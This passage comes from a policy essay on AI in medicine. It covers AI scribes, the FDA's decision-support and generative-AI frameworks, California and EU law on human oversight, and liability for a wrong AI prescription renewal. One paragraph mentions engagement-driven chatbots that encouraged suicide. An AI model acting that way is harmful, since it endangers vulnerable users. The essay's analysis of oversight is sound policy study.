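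AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the notes, are an early test of Topol's claim. The best evidence for it comes from Tan (2026), *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, a study of nine clinicians at a Singapore hospital. Observers timed 169 consultations, some with a scribe and some without. With the scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes per visit instead of 5.3, and there was eye contact for 77.1% of the consultation instead of 69.6%. Visit length did not change significantly. Of 39 patients surveyed after visits with the scribe, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more.

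This shows that presence can improve without longer visits, but the gain is modest. Multiplying the averages gives about 8.0 minutes of eye contact per visit without the scribe and 8.4 with it, a difference of roughly 24 seconds.

The American data partly support Sparrow and Hatherley. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a study of five US hospitals in which clinicians with AI scribes spent 13 fewer minutes a day in the electronic record and saw half a patient more each week. Holmgren and colleagues found in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* that doctors who adopted scribes had 0.8 more visits a week than those who did not, an increase UCSF puts at 2.8%. The adopters also billed for slightly more work per visit.

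Half a visit takes up only part of the time saved. Saving 13 minutes a day frees 65 minutes over a five-day week, and half of a 30-minute visit takes 15. The rest may have gone to patients, other paperwork or getting home on time. Patients don't seem to have noticed much, since *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review of six studies, found no significant change in their satisfaction. It also found that notes got longer, as Sparrow and Hatherley predicted would happen when technology makes recording easier.

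*Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* describes how companies that first sold scribes as a cure for burnout now also promote them as a way to increase revenue. A hospital that pays for a scribe through extra billing will find it hard to let doctors spend the saved time talking with patients.

But more visits can also help patients. In a place like Utah, where many adults have no regular doctor, an extra appointment could give someone time with a doctor for the first time in years. Topol and his critics mostly discuss patients who already have an appointment. A clinic with a long waiting list has to weigh extra minutes for those patients against a first visit for someone else, and AI doesn't make that choice easier.

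### Should machines do the caring?

Joseph Weizenbaum thought that some work should stay with people even if machines could do it. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he objected to putting a computer in any role that depends on respect, understanding and love between people. His objection did not depend on how well the computer performed, so higher empathy scores for chatbots don't refute it.

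The sociologist Allison Pugh gives this view a more practical basis. For *The Last Human Job* (2024), she interviewed and observed people such as doctors, therapists, teachers and chaplains. She calls their work connective labour, in which one person works to understand another and the other feels seen. On her account, the understanding passes between two people and isn't a quality of the words. Rubin and colleagues' results fit that well, since identical replies were valued less when they no longer seemed to come from a person. Pugh also found that schedules, checklists and data entry already crowd out connective labour, so keeping a human in the job doesn't guarantee it.

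Lantos had nearly the opposite experience. In *Humans for technique, chatbots for understanding*, he describes developing a dangerous heart rhythm. His cardiologists offered a pacemaker, a defibrillator or drugs without making clear which was right for him, and one told him that he was in "an evidence-free zone". ChatGPT explained his outlook at his own pace, first optimistically and then pessimistically. His doctors treated him successfully, but the chatbot was better at helping him understand. If his case is typical, he writes, AI will be "both the brains and the heart" and doctors will become technicians.

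His case may not be typical. Lantos is a doctor who can ask for citations and judge the answers, and a frightened patient without that training might not know which version to believe. But he compared AI with the busy specialists he met rather than with an ideal physician, and he argues that medicine was becoming impersonal long before AI, as hospitals organised care around measurements and protocols. In the future he predicts, people would still be in the room, but they would be there to place catheters and stents, not to explain. Machines would supply the judgement, and patients would get very little of what Pugh describes, even with a human present.

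For many patients, the alternative to AI is nobody. Festor and colleagues summarise the argument that human empathy is limited and favours people close to us, while an AI system can offer support without tiring. They cite a report that a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support. They also warn of chatbots built to keep users engaged, some of which have encouraged suicide. Some US states now restrict AI therapy. Even so, a patient who is awake and afraid at night may be better off with a well-tested voice agent than alone.

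Whether a machine's company is better than none depends on why patients would otherwise have none. Pugh worries that the "better than none" argument will make human attention a luxury, and Dworkin expects the poor to get AI medicine while the rich keep their doctors. A hospital that gives patients an agent to talk to at night, when no nurse is free, has added something. But if it then cuts the night staff because patients have the agent, the hospital itself is causing the lack of human company that makes the agent seem worthwhile.

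## What does the law require, and who answers for harm?

Laws in the United States and Europe still reserve many clinical decisions for people, but they seldom specify how carefully those people must check an AI system's work. It is also unclear who would pay if an AI system harmed a patient, because courts have decided very few cases about AI in medicine.

### Who may prescribe in the United States?

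Each US state decides who may practise medicine and prescribe drugs. Federal law relies on those decisions when it requires pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner.

Utah promised not to enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic, but it did not license the company's AI system. The promise binds Utah's regulators but not the federal government, so it doesn't settle whether a renewal that no doctor has approved is a valid prescription under federal law.

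The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a short bill in Congress, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the product. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is a contract, so it might not meet the requirement for a state statute. The bill has no rules on clinician review or on who pays for mistakes. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

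### When does decision support become a medical device?

The FDA regulates products, not the practice of medicine. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the agency's device rules. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or similar patterns.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as records and guidelines.
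3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program could qualify if it advises a doctor to stop lisinopril and shows her the potassium result and the guideline behind the advice, but not if it sends the same advice straight to the patient.

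The FDA relaxed its interpretation of this test in January 2026. In its 2022 guidance, the agency generally treated software as a device if it gave one recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition requires only that the doctor be able to review the reasoning. Nobody has to show that doctors do review it, or that reviewing it helps them catch errors, and the dermatology experiment gives reason to doubt that it helps. The exemption therefore relies on a human check that may be weak.

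### The FDA's two risk axes

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI suggests judging risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, and the second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity. For a blood pressure drug, they might look like this:

| Activity | Example |
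|---|---|
| Non-directive | Shows the patient's last potassium result |
| Action directing | Advises renewing or stopping the drug |
| Action taking with a professional's supervision | Sends the renewal while a clinician supervises |
| Fully autonomous | Sends the renewal with no clinician involved |

The second axis separates tasks that rank the same on the first. An agent that renews allergy tablets and one that renews blood thinners may be equally autonomous, but wrongly renewing a blood thinner can kill the patient.

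A product can also move along the first axis during a single conversation. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) cites the FDA's observation that a conversational device may begin by giving a patient information and end by telling the patient what to do. A company that tests only the start of these conversations will underestimate the risk.

In Lenz's account of the framework, the probability of harm rises as oversight falls. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but the experiments on human review show that it isn't always true. A regulator that gives a product credit for supervision should therefore ask for evidence that that product's supervisors catch its errors.

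The FDA is considering a form of testing before sale that it calls competency assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The first part, benchmarking, tests the software's knowledge, safety behaviour and analytic ability on standard datasets. The second, clinical confirmation, tests it in conditions closer to practice. Companies might use past patient records, actors playing patients, or "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on live cases without affecting care. Lenz thinks these are largely familiar methods under new names, and that the harder problem is deciding how many cases a company must test.

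By the rule of three, a company would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitored their products closely afterwards, for example through repeated benchmarking and clinicians' review of samples. Small samples would miss most rare errors, however. Lenz doubts the FDA will accept more uncertainty before sale, because it has suggested doing so before and been reluctant to follow through.

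Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA paper also doesn't explain which generative tools count as devices, or how much evidence each combination of activity and consequence would require. The FDA paper notes that some agents may fall outside device regulation. It proposes no separate framework for agents regulated as devices, but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight.

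The FDA is clearer about products built on another company's language model. The device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product and can't leave that to the model's developer. But the developer may update the model after the device is on sale, so the FDA asks how manufacturers would detect and respond to such updates.

None of this is binding. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and its main guidance years later.

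### What California signed and vetoed

California's legislature passed three bills in 2026 that dealt with the human role in clinical AI. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed SB 903 and AB 2575. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for that year, but lost two that would have protected health workers.

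AB 1979 is the broadest. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a health facility, clinic or doctor's office may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. When an AI system's output informs a patient's care, the facility must take reasonable steps to ensure a licensed provider can still use independent judgement. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents this as letting doctors "make the final call".

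A California clinic that let an AI system renew lisinopril without a prescriber would almost certainly break this rule. On Liu and Liu's scale, the law limits clinics to A2 for any task that requires a licence. But it doesn't stop a prescriber from approving renewals without reading them, because she still has the ability to use her judgement.

The law is less clear about software that the FDA has authorised to work alone, such as LumineticsCore. If deciding who needs an eye specialist is a function reserved for licensed professionals, a California clinic may now need a licensed professional to confirm each result, because AB 1979 has no exception for FDA-authorised products. Regulators could avoid this by treating the software's output as a screening result instead of a diagnosis. The rule covers facilities and practices but not every company that offers an app to the public, though ordinary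 licensing law still applies to those companies.

### What could AI score, say and decide in therapy?

SB 903 would have set much more specific limits for psychotherapy. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that it passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1 before the governor vetoed it. The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), is one of the most careful attempts so far to divide a clinical task between AI and people.

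| Task | What AI could have done without a clinician's approval |
|---|---|
| Score | Give a standard questionnaire, add up the score by its published rules and send it to a licensed professional |
| Say | Handle appointments, or suggest that someone who describes serious concerns see a professional. Therapeutic conversation only with a product the FDA had cleared or approved for it, and only in compliance with federal privacy law |
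| Decide | Nothing about diagnosis, treatment, or how urgently someone needs care |

Many clinics use a depression questionnaire called the PHQ-9, which has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. Under SB 903, an AI system could have added up a patient's answers and sent the total, say 16, to a therapist. The system would have needed a professional's review and approval before telling the patient that 16 suggests moderately severe depression or moving her up the waiting list.

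This division leaves judgement to a person and has the machine do only the arithmetic, but it could have caused harm in an emergency. The last question on the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. If a patient reported such thoughts at two in the morning, a strict reading of the bill would have let the AI system send her answers to a professional but not mark them as urgent, because only a human could decide urgency. A better rule would let AI speed up any patient's access to human help and require approval only when it would slow that access.

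Supporters and opponents disagreed about the purpose of the human step. Nonalgorithmic quotes the technology trade group TechNet, which said that an earlier version put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake tools when therapists were already scarce. Nonalgorithmic, written by a physician, defends that bottleneck because a clinician can see when moderate use of a counselling agent has turned into many hours a day. Software could easily count the hours, but it would have more trouble determining why the patient was using the agent so much.

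Illinois has had a stricter law since August 2025, also called the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Therapists there may use AI for administration and record-keeping, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions independently or detect emotions. A licensed professional must approve any treatment plan that AI drafts, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. SB 903 would have let an agent like Limbic's talk to patients alone once the FDA had cleared it, but the Illinois law has no such exception.

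### Insurers' decisions and patients' messages

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, signed in 2024, requires physician oversight when an insurer uses AI to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, according to EMARKETER's *New California laws aim for fair use of healthcare AI*. The act forbids AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed professional to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such denial individually.

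These laws focus on refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve requests automatically. Requiring a human for refusals is sensible because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. But Cigna's doctors had formally signed their denials too, so a rule that requires a doctor's decision needs a way to check that the doctor made one. Regulators could ask insurers for the time doctors spend on each case and the share of denials overturned on appeal.

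According to Pluribus News' *Calif. sets guardrails for AI in health care*, a second California law, signed with that one, requires providers to disclose when generative AI has written a message to a patient, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. A clinic can therefore omit the disclosure by having a doctor approve the draft, even if she misses a serious error in it, as many doctors in the messaging experiment did. A third California law, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from posing as licensed clinicians, according to Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*.

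### Human oversight under Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the risk, the design must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
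- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each case, so a human on the loop can be enough. For example, a pharmacist who watches an agent's prescription renewals and can cancel them might satisfy it. A separate article requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That puts part of the duty on the employer, who controls how many cases each reviewer gets.

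The duty on automation bias may be the weakest, because the trial of doctors trained in AI in Pakistan suggested that awareness doesn't prevent the bias. Manufacturers could instead test whether overseers catch planted errors under a realistic workload, which would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a warning in the manual.

These requirements do not apply to medical devices yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 set them to take effect on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028, and in December it proposed changing the device rules so that most of the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly to medical devices. Manufacturers still have to meet Europe's existing device rules.

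Europe has been clearer about compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

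### Who answers for one wrong renewal?

In Utah, who answers for harm would depend on many separate duties. Suppose the pilot reaches Phase 2, in which doctors review renewals only after they take effect. The woman on lisinopril asks Doctronic for a renewal. A hospital found last month that her potassium was high, but nobody told her. The AI system checks her prescription history, finds nothing wrong and sends her pharmacy a renewal for 90 days of tablets. Two days later, a contracted doctor reads the system's notes and agrees with the renewal. A week after that, the woman is in intensive care with a dangerous heart rhythm.

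| Party | What it controlled | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | The questions, the data the system used and the rules for escalation | The state accepted the design, and a doctor agreed with the renewal |
| The contracted doctor | Whether to ask for more information or cancel the renewal | The notes contained no warning |
| The state | The pilot's rules and drug list | Legal immunity |
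| The pharmacy | Whether to dispense or query the order | The dose and drug looked normal |
| The hospital | Whether she heard about her potassium | Her own doctor was responsible for follow-up |
| The patient | Her answers | She answered honestly |

Doctronic had the most control over what went wrong, because it chose to let the system renew lisinopril without a recent blood test. A critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* made this gap public in August 2026, so the company could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen it. The woman could claim that Doctronic was negligent or that its product was defective, though US courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

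The pilot doesn't shield the company from such a claim. Under Utah's AI law, a sandbox company must still meet every legal requirement that its agreement doesn't expressly waive, and the state's promise concerns licensing enforcement. Doctronic has said it has malpractice insurance covering the AI system. But its terms of service disclaimed malpractice liability until at least May 2026, when the state proposed removing that language. A court might refuse to enforce such a disclaimer, but patients who read it could wrongly conclude they had no claim.

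The doctor's legal position depends on the phase. In Phase 1, she must approve the prescription before it is released, so the woman could bring an ordinary malpractice claim against her. In Phase 2, the doctor reviews it too late to stop the first tablets but could still telephone the woman. The woman would have to show that a reasonable doctor would have asked for a blood test, and some reviewers in the pilot did ask for laboratory results. In Phase 3, doctors review only 5–10% of renewals, so there is at least a 90% chance that no doctor would have seen this one.

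The state would be hard to sue because Utah law generally protects it from claims over decisions to grant or refuse licences and similar approvals. The public body that decided how much review patients needed is therefore probably the party least likely to pay damages if that decision was wrong.

The pharmacist could see that the order came from an AI system, but could not see the potassium result. Courts in many states, including Utah, generally expect the prescribing doctor to warn patients about a drug's risks, so they have limited the pharmacist's duty. That reasoning assumes a doctor has considered the patient. If no doctor has, a court might expect more from the pharmacist, or find that nobody had the duty to warn.

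Splitting the blame can reduce what the patient receives. In Utah, each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault. If her losses were $200,000 and a jury blamed Doctronic for 60%, the doctor for 10% and the hospital for 30%, she would receive $140,000 if she had sued only Doctronic and the doctor. To recover the full $200,000, she would have to identify all three, including the hospital, which may not know its test result mattered.

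### The moral crumple zone

The doctor in this example has little control but is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

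One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators at first put much of the blame on the operators, who had misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. But a light on their control panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed, and the valve was stuck open. A doctor who reviews a renewal from a chatbot's notes risks similar blame if the notes record that the patient reported no problems but omit that a blood test is missing.

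California law prohibits a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have prevented companies from avoiding blame by arguing that a clinician should have intervened.

That argument relies on the idea of a superseding cause, a later event significant enough to end an earlier party's responsibility. For example, hospital software might wrongly rate a patient with sepsis as low risk, a nurse might accept the rating, and the patient might die. The developer could argue that the nurse's failure to override the software ended its own responsibility for the death. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), neither the developer nor the hospital that chose the software could have used this defence. They could still have argued that the nurse was partly at fault, and a jury might have assigned her, say, 20%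 of the blame.

The bill might have changed fewer verdicts than either side expected. Courts seldom treat a foreseeable mistake as a superseding cause, and a developer that knows about the experiments on human review can hardly claim it couldn't foresee that a reviewer would miss an error. A clear rule would still have spared injured patients from arguing this in each case.

Most of the dispute was over another part of AB 2575, which protected workers who overrode an AI system or relied on it. National Nurses United supported the bill partly because it would stop companies from scapegoating health workers who had used the tool. A coalition of hospitals, physicians and insurers opposed the bill in a letter published by the California Hospital Association. They argued that it would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision, which could harm patients.

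The final text was narrower than that. It would have barred an employer from punishing a worker *solely* for overriding or relying on the software. The worker would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow the employer's policies, except a policy of always deferring to the software. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who carelessly ignored a correct alarm. The coalition's point about evidence was stronger, because a hospital would often have had to prove that carelessness was the real reason for the discipline.

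The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, proposed a framework for clinical AI liability in 2026 that calls for clear accountability. Since 2019, its policy has been that developers of autonomous clinical AI should be liable for the system's failures and insured against them. If someone requires doctors to use an AI system in a way that stops them from reducing its risks, the AMA wants whoever imposed the requirement to be liable. Doctors stand to benefit from this position, but it would also put the cost on those who can change the product or the workload.

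SB 903 would have applied a similar principle to therapists. An employer that required an AI tool would have been responsible for deploying it lawfully, and a therapist would not have faced discipline for a violation caused solely by a feature outside her control. She would still have been responsible for how she used the tool, which matters because a reviewer who could never be liable would have one less reason to read the file.

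### Should an AI system hold a licence?

Some proposals would license AI agents much as states license doctors. An agent would pass tests, work under supervision and gain independence in stages, and a board could suspend its licence if it performed badly. Licensing is appealing because existing device rules suit products with a fixed purpose, while an agent's work can look more like a clinician's. Utah's phases already resemble a doctor's training. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA as saying that its approach to assessing competency takes inspiration from clinicians' credentialing but would be adapted to medical device law.

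Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, objects to treating agents as clinicians. As Nonalgorithmic reports, he argues that an agent is still "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any licensed clinician.

A doctor who handles 40 prescription renewals a day and makes one serious error in every 1,000 will make an error about every 25 working days. An AI system with the same error rate that handles 40,000 renewals a day will make about 40 errors daily. Its errors may also share a single cause, such as a missing field in the record, and affect many similar patients before anyone notices. An error rate that a licensing board would tolerate in one doctor could therefore be unacceptable in a system used across a state.

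A licence also gives a doctor a reason to work carefully, because she could lose her livelihood, and that threat doesn't carry over to software. Her skills usually change slowly after she qualifies, whereas a company can replace its model overnight, and the new version may make different mistakes with the same drugs. A licence for AI would therefore have to cover a specific version and set of tasks and require new tests after each significant update, which would make it much like the FDA's authorisation of a device.

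Licensing an AI system also raises the problem of compensation. A licensed doctor can be sued and usually has insurance. An AI system has no money of its own, so a licence would help an injured patient only if the law also made a company responsible for everything the system did under that licence. Otherwise the developer could present the agent as an independent practitioner, and the agent would take the blame but be unable to pay the patient. A state that wants staged testing and the power to suspend an agent could put both in the company's permit and require the company to carry insurance.

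## Which decisions should stay with a human?

A human should make the decisions that force treatment on someone, ration care or depend on what a patient values. A human should check other clinical decisions when doing so improves the result, and a few routine decisions may be better without a check.

Not everyone would divide the work this way. Doctors' organisations want a physician to oversee every clinical use of AI. Others would expand an AI system's authority one task at a time as it performs well, or adjust supervision to the setting. The most radical proposal is to remove the human wherever human review makes care worse.

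### A physician over every clinical use

In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy that AI should assist clinicians rather than make decisions autonomously, and that physicians should oversee it whenever clinicians use it in patient care. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, tools for diagnosis, prescribing or managing care must be part of a physician-led team and work under the treating physician's direction.

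Two months later, the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) set out five "enduring responsibilities" of physicians:

1. keep patients' trust through empathy, conversation and shared decisions
2. use clinical judgement and answer for the results
3. lead changes in how clinics deliver care
4. make sure that clinics use technology safely, fairly and on good evidence
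5. prepare future doctors, who must still be able to work without AI.

The framework describes judgement as balancing risks and making decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. It says the aim is not to keep every task physicians do today, and that physicians should help decide which tasks technology can support. That allows AI a larger role than the June policy seems to.

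The strictness of the AMA's position depends on what "oversight" means. An insulin controller can change its dose 288 times a day, and no doctor could approve each change. If oversight means prior approval, the policy would rule out one of the best-tested uses of AI in medicine. If it means that a physician chooses the patients, sets the limits and watches the results, insulin controllers already meet the requirement, and an agent that renews prescriptions might too. AMIA, the American association for medical informatics, calls "human in the loop" a widely endorsed but poorly defined concept. It suggests specifying whether the loop is designing the system, using it with a patient or governing it.

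John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, defended the human role in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* by doubting that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He is probably right, but his example combines the patient's wish to have someone beside him with his wish to get the right treatment. Whether a doctor or software should read his heart tracing first depends on their error rates.

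The physicians Parsons and Rodman make a better argument. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their view that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment because AI can't accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome. This argument doesn't depend on AI making more mistakes than doctors, so it still holds if the software improves.

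But someone can be accountable without approving each case. A medical director can answer for an agent's renewals because she chose its limits and can switch it off. Under Utah's draft law, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, the company behind a clinical AI system would be accountable as a provider is, with no protection from malpractice claims. Accountability is a reason to name a responsible person or company for every use of AI, but it isn't enough reason to require a person to approve each case.

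### Authority earned one task at a time

In October 2026, the AMA published a second framework, this time for AI agents. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports its principle that agents may carry out clinical functions only if evidence supports their use and they continue to perform well. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. The AMA had rejected autonomous decision-makers in June, but this framework describes how an agent could be given clinical authority. The two positions are consistent only if the June policy allows humans to oversee an agent without approving every case.

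The automation scope of practice, a more detailed version of this idea, records what an AI system may do in a particular clinic, much as a hospital lists the procedures a surgeon may perform. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sorts tasks into four tiers. Drafting notes and summarising records need only a check before signing. Suggested diagnoses and drug warnings need a clinician's explicit acceptance. Routine actions under fixed rules, such as scheduling follow-up or helping to sort stable outpatient referrals, may go ahead without case-by-case approval. Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing, treatment selection and withholding urgent care always stay with a physician.

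A clinic then tightens the review if an error could do serious harm, if the action is urgent or hard to reverse, if the AI is uncertain or disagrees with the clinician, or if bias could distort the result. The level of review can also change with the patient. An agent allowed to handle a routine task for a stable patient should lose that permission when she becomes unstable or her data are incomplete.

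These are sensible rules, but the list of protected tasks is too broad. LumineticsCore already makes a diagnosis without a physician, within a narrow task and supported by trial evidence. However, the framework's examples are intended as a starting point for local adaptation.

A clinic also has to justify each permission, which it can do with a safety case. The 2020 article *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes this as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use in a defined environment. For the woman on lisinopril, the clinic might claim that its agent can safely renew the drug for adults on a stable dose. It would argue that the main dangers are high potassium, failing kidneys and pregnancy, and that the agent escalates whenever it finds one of them or lacks a recent test. It would present evidence, such as the agent's results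 on past cases and planted errors, and list the risks that remain.

A critic can learn more from this than from an agreement rate, because she can challenge a particular step. She might point out that the agent sees only the clinic's own laboratory results, so it would miss a high potassium result recorded at another hospital. The clinic would then have to connect the other records, narrow what the agent is permitted to do, or justify accepting the risk.

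It must also be possible to narrow what the agent is permitted to do. Liu and Liu note that unchanged software can become unsuitable for a patient when the patient's situation changes. If the woman starts a second drug that raises potassium, the evidence about patients on lisinopril alone no longer applies to her. Their safety case would specify in advance when the agent loses authority, who takes over and how quickly that person must respond.

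Competence alone may not justify leaving a decision to a machine. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), which discusses robots that touch patients, argues that the ability to recover from a failure should limit what even a competent machine may do. It asks whether someone could detect the failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat the harm, and whether the damage would stay within bounds. The same questions apply to drugs. A patient who gets slightly too much insulin can take sugar, but nobody can remove chemotherapy once it has been infused.

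None of these proposals has been shown to make care safer, and all leave a hard choice about how much evidence is enough. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that sets a low standard of evidence. A company would get a provisional two-year licence for its AI service, and a full one once the service performed as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state took more than 90 days to decide, the company would get the provisional licence automatically, based on its own sworn statement. An AI system could then have authority over patients before anyone outside the company had judged the evidence. Earlier versions of the bill failed to pass in Idaho and Iowa.

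### The same software in a different setting

Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA official, thinks the right amount of oversight depends on how people use the product. In six "first principles" published in September 2026 and summarised by Nonalgorithmic, he rejects comparing agents to licensed clinicians, and he objects to licensing them as such. He also wants independent checks of companies' promotional claims, responsibility shared between regulators and professionals, and close attention to conditions of use, which include the patients and tasks a system may handle, the data it may use and the supervision it needs.

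Sharfstein gives the example of an agent that adjusts blood pressure drugs. A patient may trust it if her physician recommends it, but the same technology may be riskier if people can use it without an established relationship with a physician. He wants clinicians and their professional organisations to work with developers on which patients an agent serves, how it relates to human clinicians and how far patients can use it on their own.

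For the woman on lisinopril, the setting could matter more than the software. In her own clinic, the agent can read her blood tests, and a nurse who knows her can call if something looks odd. On a public app, the same agent may see only her prescription history. Both versions could get the same rating on the FDA's two axes, which are what the software does and how bad a wrong output would be.

This approach is vulnerable because conditions tend to loosen. A company earns more when more people can use its product, and each relaxation can look small. Utah's AI office, for example, recommended encouraging patients to share their health records but letting them decline. Someone therefore has to check that the conditions in the safety case still hold and be able to stop the agent when they don't.

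### Should the human step aside?

In August 2026, four authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that human review will soon do more harm than good in much of medicine. Advisory Board (2026) names them as the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the researcher Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the online care company Curai Health. Vinod and Neal Khosla could profit if people accept their argument, just as doctors benefit from the AMA's argument.

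Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* says that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. It adds that when AI is consistently better than people at a task, AI alone also beats people working with AI. The pooled experiments described earlier broadly support this second claim, and the break-even formula explains why. But AI alone may not be better at every task in a clinic, because error rates vary by task and the reviewer may have facts the AI lacks.

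The physician Robert Wachter, who has written a book on AI in healthcare, accepts that AI often does better when given a tidy set of facts. But he has cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople supplied the facts than when it read written cases. In a reply that Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness. One turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into "a bad headache", which they think a real patient wouldn't do. That is plausible, but frightened or stoical patients also play down their symptoms.

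They also cite evidence that AI can gather facts well. In consultations with actors playing patients, experts rated Google's AMIE favourably for drawing out the main complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for doctors, and for asking about medicines in 68%, compared with 45%. Their best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real online visits, in which AI interviewed each patient and its treatment recommendations scored higher than the physicians'. However, the visits covered a limited range of common complaints, and the raters knew which recommendations came from the AI. The physicians could see the AI's advice, but nobody recorded whether they had looked at it, so the study provides little evidence on whether their review made good advice worse.

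Even if AI gives better advice, patients may not do better. Ranji bases this warning, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, on decades of work on hospital quality, which distinguishes the process of care from its outcome. A system could follow the prescribing guidelines perfectly, which is a process, but if the patient can't afford the tablets, the outcome, her blood pressure, would stay the same.

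Wachter's other objection is the "doorman" problem. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door saves a salary but loses someone who also called taxis and kept out intruders. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that doctors' mistakes kill people, whereas keeping a doorman doesn't. They compare medicine to driving and say that people in cars with automatic safety features still cause more deaths than Waymo's driverless cars. But a missed cancer, unlike a crash, may go unnoticed for years, so it is much harder to know when medical AI has become safer than doctors.

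Both sides could be partly right, because a clinic can keep a doctor for the work Wachter values without having her approve decisions that the AI makes better than she does. But the clinic might not be willing to pay her for that work alone.

### When the alternative is no care

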